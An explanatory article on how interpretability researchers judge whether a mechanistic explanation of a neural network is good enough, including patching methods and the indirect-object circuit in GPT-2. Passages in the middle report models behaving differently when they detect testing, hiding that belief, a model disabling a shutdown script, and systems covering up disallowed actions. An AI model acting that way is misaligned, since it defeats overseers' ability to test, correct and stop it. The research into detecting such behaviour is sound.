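# How interpretability researchers decide a mechanistic explanation is good enough

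## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and the evidence offered for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and by what computation. Such accounts are hard to produce because developers don't write the computations themselves. They design a training process that sets the numbers inside the network, and they can rarely explain how the resulting network works.

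*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's work as reverse engineering. Researchers take a network apart, as they would an engine, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them. The field has no agreed standard for how much testing is enough, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of a good explanation among the field's main problems. Researchers stop testing on different grounds, and anyone judging a claimed explanation needs to know how strong those grounds are.

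### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, so a name early in a sentence can affect a prediction at its end. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each MLP layer consists of many neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive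 numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The transformer's final layer produces logits, one raw score for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula converts these into probabilities. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the text that actually came next, and training reduces it.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that the researcher claims carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020) introduced the idea, claiming that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied it to transformers.

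### An invented example

Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. One set of weights does this with three ReLU units. Unit A adds the two inputs, unit B adds them and subtracts 1, and unit C copies the first input. The output is A minus twice B, plus zero times C. We call this the counting network because A counts how many inputs are on. B brings the output back to 0 when both are on. A and B make up the circuit, and C is outside it because its outgoing weight is zero.

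The comparing network does the same job differently. Unit D subtracts the second input from the first, unit E subtracts the first from the second, and both apply ReLU. The output is D plus E.

| Inputs | Counting network: A, B | Counting network: output | Output with B set to zero | Comparing network: D, E | Comparing network: output | Output with E set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
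| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs of the two networks are identical, and no amount of further testing on these four inputs would separate them.

Looking at activations helps, but it can mislead. Nothing downstream uses unit C, but a researcher who records it can read off the first input perfectly and might wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Researchers can decode information from a network even when it plays no part in the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats moving from "this can be decoded" to "the network uses this" as one of several inferences that researchers tend to make without enough evidence.

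Interventions supply the missing evidence. One kind, ablation, replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Setting C to zero changes nothing. Setting B to zero makes the counting network's answer wrong only when both inputs are on, while setting E to zero makes the comparing network's answer wrong only when the second input alone is on. These interventions therefore distinguish two networks whose answers never differ in ordinary running. The result also depends on the replacement value. B's average over the four inputs is 0.25, and fixing B at that value makes every output wrong, by 0.5 on three inputs and by 1.5 on the fourth. A researcher who used zero would conclude that B matters only when both inputs are on, while one who used the average might think it contributes on every input.

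Weights are a different sort of evidence because they also apply to inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the weights above show that inputs of 2 and 0 would give an output of 0 in the counting network and 2 in the comparing network. This is quick to work out with five units, but a language model has vastly more weights, and its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a large weight between two of them has no obvious meaning. In practice, researchers read a few weights and test the rest of the explanation by intervening on activations.

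### Patching in a real model

Researchers' most common intervention is activation patching, which copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another to test what the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift picks out components that deal with the landmark, not those that deal with English or with the fact that the answer is a place. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead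 pick out components that track the language. A patching result is therefore always about the difference between the two chosen inputs.

The result also depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying from a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not. This tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Suppose a later component fires only if two earlier ones both do. Noising either earlier component breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising one of them restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either earlier component is enough to make the later one fire, denoising finds both, but noising one of them misses it because the other keeps the behaviour intact.

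Real models contain this kind of redundancy, where either component will do. When a researcher ablates certain attention heads, "backup" heads that were previously idle take over part of their function. An intervention therefore measures a part's contribution together with the rest of the system's response to losing it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was. Neuroscientists face the same problem in living brains. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches stops the singing at once, but a permanent lesion in the same place causes only a passing deficit.

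Even a clean effect does not reveal what the component computes. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour), causal role (the operation it performs) and organisation (how the roles depend on one another). The table above shows that B is relevant when both inputs are on. To support the further claim that B computes "the count, less one", researchers need predictions that some other account of B would get wrong.

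### Why someone has to decide to stop

The full list of a network's weights and operations is its only complete description, but this exact account explains nothing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "re-description fallacy" for treating phrases such as "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" as if they settled questions about causal mechanisms. A very simple description, such as "it checks whether the inputs differ", is easy to understand and true of both invented networks, but it doesn't describe how they differ. Useful explanations fall between these extremes and leave out some of the detail. *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes that explanation requires distillation, in which a coarser causal model replaces the full one in the hope that it is a faithful simplification.

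How much detail a mechanistic explanation needs depends partly on who is asking. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the relevant elements of a system depend on a person's goals. In the neuroscience paper *When mechanistic models explain*, Carl Craver (2006) distinguishes an ideally complete model, which includes every relevant feature of a mechanism, from a pragmatically complete one, which includes enough for the request at hand. Ideally complete models hardly exist, and would be too unwieldy to help anyone understand the mechanism. Craver also warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", though harmless when they mark a gap that someone means to fill later, can hide the gap and give an illusion of understanding.

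Researchers also have to choose the units in which they describe a network, and this choice can affect what they find, since a tool designed to find circuits will tend to return them. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons, attention heads and whole layers have all proved to be poor units for dividing up a network. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of units as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

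So a researcher has to choose a level of explanation, accept some omissions and decide when to stop. The evidence they base these decisions on is their stopping rule, whether or not they state it. Some do, including Heimersheim and Nanda, who suggest looking for a circuit that restores, say, 90% of the model's performance rather than all of it. They prefer a circuit that restores 80% with 1% of the components to one that restores 90% with 10%.

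That openness seems to be unusual. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers for a related kind of openness, which was whether they stated the assumptions under which their evidence would single out the proposed cause. Six discussed such assumptions in part, four did not discuss them, and none gave them a separate section. Five treated a good score on some validation measure as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of method, kept the score and the causal claim separate. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person did the coding. Their follow-up on thirty papers also found no dedicated section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could have missed sections in the body of a paper. The audit is therefore better evidence that researchers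 treat validation scores as causal support than of how often they do so. It is consistent with the judgement of Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom do this research themselves, that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has been common in the field.

Where the ground for stopping is visible, it is usually one of the following, or a mixture.

- Behavioural match: the proposed circuit, running alone, reproduces the full network's behaviour closely, a property known as faithfulness. This could miss a different mechanism with the same outputs, as the counting and comparing networks have.
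- Partial weight evidence: the weights that the researcher has read fit the proposed computation. This could miss whatever the unread weights do; somebody who read only A's weights would take the counting network for an adding machine.
- A reference construction: a network whose weights somebody set by hand, or compiled from a program, does the same job by the proposed mechanism. This could miss that the trained network does the job in another way.
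- A small residual: the explanation leaves little of the network's behaviour, loss or activity unaccounted for. This could miss a part that matters rarely; if both inputs were on only once in a hundred cases, an account of the counting network without B would still be right 99 times.

Some researchers want a checklist to replace these private choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that a claim to have found a minimal circuit should come with evidence that the circuit is small and sufficient and that its parts are necessary. The claim should also be supported by tests on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and evidence that the result is stable when the random starting point or an arbitrary tie-break changes. A toy circuit explanation passed most of these checks in the paper's auditing tool but failed on stability.

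### How a mechanism could work and how it does

A network built by hand, like the reference construction, proves that a mechanism could produce the behaviour. Craver, a philosopher of science, calls this a how-possibly model. It describes parts and activities that would yield the phenomenon if they existed and were organised in the right way. A how-actually model describes the real components, activities and organisation that do yield it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit the known facts about the parts to varying degrees. A phenomenal model ranks below all three because it reproduces inputs and outputs without describing the internal mechanism. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way.

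Craver's main case is the 1952 model of the nerve impulse by the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. Their equations predicted the shape, speed and threshold of the impulse in the squid's giant axon. One term, *m*³*h*, governs the flow of sodium into the cell. It can be read as describing three particles that must move into place within the membrane while a fourth stays out of the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had that picture in mind but refused to claim it was correct. "The success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", they wrote, because equations of a very different form would probably have fitted the data equally well. The sketch became an explanation through later work on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that researchers learned to isolate, sequence, alter and block. Parts of the equations did turn out to correspond roughly to features of those channels,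 but nobody could have known this from the fit, and Craver attributes it to luck.

Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network and change any weight, which gives them far better access than Hodgkin and Huxley had. But the logic of the inference is the same, so a circuit that matches the network's outputs may still be only a how-possibly model, meaning it describes a mechanism that could produce those outputs but may not be the one the network uses.

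Craver says that to show a possible mechanism is the actual one, researchers should study more than normal operation. They should also examine the conditions under which the behaviour fails, artificial conditions, and by-products that serve no function. Rival mechanisms that agree on the standard cases often behave differently in these other cases, as the counting and comparing networks do when someone sets a unit to zero or inputs a 2. Real parts should also be detectable by several independent methods, and researchers should be able to use them to change other parts.

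This requirement faces two objections. The first is that it demands too close a match. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) reports the worry that a later rule of Craver's is too strict for modern computational neuroscience, because it seems to require a fairly direct correspondence between the parts of a model and the parts of the mechanism. The second is that there may be no single actual mechanism to find at the level a researcher has chosen. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this possibility on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

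Craver concedes that no clear threshold of evidence separates real components from useful fictions. Biophysicists argued for years over whether ion channels were real. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, a senior figure in the field, wrote to the young researcher Bertil Hille that he was worried Hille might be pushing some of his channel arguments "pretty far", but the channels turned out to be real.

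## Deciding what the explanation must achieve

Before researchers can call an explanation good enough, they have to decide what it is supposed to achieve. They have to choose which behaviour it covers and on which inputs, how much detail it goes into, and what people will use it for.

### Three choices about one finding

A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". A researcher ablates its attention heads one at a time and finds a handful whose removal stops the model from answering correctly, which shows that those heads matter for this task.

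How much a circuit explains depends on what the task is. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a logit of 10, "John" 7 and "them" 6, while the heads chosen for the circuit, running alone, give 4, 1 and 6. Both prefer "Mary" to "John" by 3, so the circuit perfectly reproduces the choice between the two names. But it doesn't reproduce the full network's next-word prediction, because its top prediction is "them" instead of "Mary".

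The researcher also has to say which sentences the explanation covers. A test on one template can't show whether the heads do the same job with three names, or in French. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend writing such limits down. For example, a result about English subject-verb agreement in the small version of GPT-2 should not be presented as a result about other languages, larger models or different tasks.

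The least detailed explanation is a list of heads. A fuller one might be that some heads detect that John appears twice and others copy the name that appears once. A still fuller one would show how the weights inside each head produce this behaviour. Critics had accused philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation of believing that every added detail improves an explanation. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and another philosopher, David Kaplan, reply that only relevant details improve it, and that relevance depends on the contrast somebody wants explained. Heads that track the repeated name are relevant to why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but they may have nothing to do with why it outputs a name rather than "the".

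On this view, a complete explanation contains everything relevant to the chosen contrast and nothing else, and an explanation with more of the relevant details is better than one with fewer, other things being equal. This is a good argument for leaving out irrelevant details. But nearly everyone stops before their explanation is complete, and the view doesn't help them decide where to stop.

The intended use can settle how much the explanation must cover. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers to similar sentences probably needs to know only which heads are involved and roughly what each one does. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour also has to know what else those heads do, since ablating them could damage other abilities. A researcher who wants to guarantee that the model never picks the wrong name would have to know about every other route to the answer.

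Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that how precisely a researcher must identify the network's internal coordinates depends on the task. Sorting inputs into two classes can work even when the coordinates are quite mixed, as long as a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the output in one direction, may require identifying only the right group of coordinates. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinate.

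### Full understanding

Some researchers want to understand the network as a whole rather than for any single use, so that their explanation will also work for inputs and purposes nobody has thought of yet. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has one of the strictest versions of this goal. It wants explanations precise enough to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights without running it on samples. It has also proposed surprise accounting, which adds up what an explanation assumes and what it leaves unexplained.

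Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar ambition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) calls that goal "far out of reach". One reason is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, were supposed to separate these concepts, but the team sees no sign that their approximation errors are going away. Backup components make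 the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so much of what they do extends over many passes through the network. The team still wants ambitious reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the claim about superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced circuits. Its example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which Cammarata now thinks was a misreading. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons (counting positive and negative activity separately) have one main function, and that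 only about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had put the interpretable share at about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

If this is right, full understanding is a much more reasonable goal. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. The percentages also describe single neurons, so somebody could know what makes every neuron fire without knowing how the neurons together produce a behaviour. Cammarata calls one improved version of the image model InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand". This is an unusually frank stopping rule, but it is hard for anybody else to apply. Readers can at least browse the network online and look for neurons that don't fit.

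### Usefulness on a measurable task

Google DeepMind now asks its interpretability researchers to begin with a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to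 repair the test.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders pushed it in the same direction. It spent much of 2024 working on them and improved their scores, including loss recovered, which measures how much of the gap in loss between a damaged baseline and the full network the explanation closes. Nobody could say what score would be good enough, or what a better one would let people do. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on an autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar data better than one built on raw activations. In March 2025 it reported mostly negative results and cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not been looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model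 knows facts about a person or place.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one kind of experiment, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. A falsifiable prediction works too, if its success doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. Google DeepMind considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than a feature whose summary page suggests it represents test awareness.

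This standard can end an investigation early. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They stopped there because they had answered their question, which was whether the behaviour had a benign explanation, without identifying any of the model's components. Researchers also need a reason to stop when they find nothing. For exploratory work, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

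One critic of this approach, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, least of all before they had the theories. The post itself says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Researchers on one project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. They turned to measurable questions only after that, such as whether strengthening the direction makes the model harder to jailbreak (to trick into breaking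 its rules). Google DeepMind thinks such freedom suits a team with early access to new models and unusually good judgement, and expects most of the post's readers to have neither.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had also moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team shifted substantially towards work it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The stated reasons are mostly that such work is needed. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning, as Google DeepMind did in the shutdown case, may reveal less in future.

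Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for doing this. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, they confirmed these cases by other methods.

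Anthropic's decision is good evidence of what one well-resourced laboratory considers worth finishing now, but weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because a team could believe it is possible and still work on more urgent problems.

### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have a third way of judging explanations, by the qualities that good ones tend to share. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply it to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), drawing on four schools of thought about what those qualities are. One quality is simplicity. Another, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, which means that the explanation would no longer account for the facts if its details were changed.

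In the Mary and John example, "these heads handle context" is easy to vary, because it would have fitted just as well if the model had answered "John". "These heads find the name that appears twice, and others copy the remaining one" is much harder to vary. It predicts that the answer will change to "John" if Mary gives the drink, and any other result would count against it.

Researchers can judge an explanation by its virtues before anyone has a use in mind for it, and doing so penalises vague explanations that might still score well on a single task. But an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity. Virtues can also conflict, as when covering more cases makes an explanation more complicated. And an explanation may have all the virtues and still be false of the network. Ayonrinde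 and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because they take many of the virtues into account at once. These proofs use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network with less work than checking every input.

### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues agree with Google DeepMind that scores such as reconstruction error reveal little about what a model has learned, but they doubt that success on a proxy task solves this problem. A proxy result supports a conclusion about other cases only if it rules out alternative internal explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

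Suppose that in a researcher's data every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. A direction in the activations that tracks the topic will pass any test for sentiment on this data. A million more reviews of the same kind won't expose the error, but one positive review of a restaurant might. Joshi and colleagues see the disappointing classifiers built on sparse autoencoders as an instance of this problem, because the training data had not narrowed down which features should carry over to new data. They also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question.

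Google DeepMind warns in its post that a lie detector could ace a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and it tells researchers to keep asking what happens on different data. Its disagreement with Joshi and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first looks. Google DeepMind relies on harder tests and habitual skepticism, while Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance the assumption under which a result should generalize, so that they know what to check and what sort of failure to expect. Joshi and colleagues borrow the mathematics for this from work on identifiability, the question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation. The mathematical guarantees hold only where the assumptions do, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the practical question is whether those assumptions hold in deployed models.

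### Whether claims outrun the evidence

Whichever standard researchers adopt, their claims should not be stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by rung on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Question | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | Training a classifier (a "probe") on activations; recording which features fire | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
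| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | For this very input, would changing A have changed B? | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but may not use it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, the layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This doesn't show that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak. The top rung concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

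The boundary between the upper two rungs is less sharp in a network than in medicine, where no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head changed, but this leaves open what else to hold fixed and whether other heads could have done the job. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

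Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of two features that have similar associations but different effects under intervention. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word and found two features that both fired on the word "green". The text that activated them most strongly looked similar, as did the words they promoted. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connects to later features for the codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Each feature mattered for "green" on one of the two questions.

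The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446, barely better than chance, when it saw the usual descriptions of what activates a feature and which words the feature promotes. With a list of the later features that each one feeds into, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

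Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often published claims go beyond their evidence. They gave each claim one rung for what its method could establish and another for what its wording asserted. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main rating from a codebook, under human oversight. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% could be read as asserting more than the method supported. Most were one rung too high, typically because a patching result was written up as "the circuit". In 12.4% the gap was two rungs, as when a probe shows that something is decodable and the model is then described as "encoding" it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overclaiming, 64%. The rate was almost the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

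Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven put the wording on the same rung for only about a third of the claims. DeepSeek V3 judged 34% of the claims too strong, the lowest share, and Mistral Large judged 66% too strong, the highest. Opus 4.5, this time working from a fixed prompt, judged 42% too strong. Joshi and colleagues point out that models trained on much the same literature could also share the same mistakes.

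The audit's results depend heavily on how one reads a few verbs. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Under the checklist, a probe result described with "encodes" would show no gap. The raters also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Excluding the cases that rest only on "the" or on a conventional verb lowers the rate to 47%. One paper rated as having a gap had described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings. The audit is best read as a measure of how easily a reader could conclude too much from a paper. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

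Lin and Liu found no paper with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. None of the ten papers in their main audit included a test that could have falsified any of those assumptions, although three partly examined how sensitive their results were.

The detailed counts in Lin and Liu's follow-up on thirty papers are unreliable. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The number of papers that treated a validation score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders treated a score this way, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suspect that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful. This is plausible, but the sample is too small to show it.

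Lin and Liu also work out what proper disclosure would look like for the Mary and John task, using an account of how GPT-2 solves it that Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The abstract would say that the claim is causal and rests on activation patching. The main text would list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. They would ask Wang and colleagues to test the first two. The third deserves a test too, because a circuit can match the model's logit difference exactly and still predict "them" instead of either name.

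## Checking that the proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour

Researchers often defend a circuit by running it alone and showing that it behaves like the whole network. The best-studied case is the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads for this task and tested it in three ways, one of which it partly failed. Other researchers have been testing the same circuit ever since, which makes it a good case for judging how strongly a close match supports a proposed circuit.

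### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is the subject, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, was 3.56.

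Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit does roughly this, with seven types of head.

| Type of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
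| Induction | 4 | Send much the same signal by another route, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

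They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes what a head sends to everything after it, so a large effect could be direct or pass through several other heads. Path patching changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver. The researchers first run the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. They then rerun the IOI sentence with every head frozen at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the three-name sentence, and they record the receiver's input. In a final run on the IOI sentence, they give the receiver that input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

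With the logits as the receiver, three heads stood out for pushing the output towards the right name and two for pushing it away. To check that the three copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then made these name movers the receiver, found the four S-inhibition heads that control where the name movers attend, and continued back to the early layers.

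They also worked out what information the S-inhibition heads send. By patching in those heads' outputs from altered sentences, they could change the position of the first "John" separately from the name itself. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. So the circuit mostly passes along where the repeated name is, and to a lesser extent which name it is, which the three-step algorithm gave no reason to expect.

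Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They kept the eight with the largest effects, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one mainly copies the wrong name.

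### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. This preserves the grammar and the information that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name is repeated. They left all the MLP layers in place, so they were testing 26 heads plus every MLP in the model.

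Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, where *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) is the average when only the circuit *C* is intact. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, the gap |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small, where *C*∖*K* is the circuit without *K* and *M*∖*K* is the model without *K*. In this example, when *K* is the whole circuit the researcher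 found, *C*∖*K* is empty but the model can still produce the answer using the other copy, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and subsets made up of all the heads of one type, and found only small gaps. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up a subset one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap it found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). The worst subsets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

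A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head *v*, there should be some subset *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* has a large effect, measured by |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|. Every head passed when the threshold was 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher can choose a different *K* for each head. One backup head passed because removing it changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers and negative heads had already been removed.

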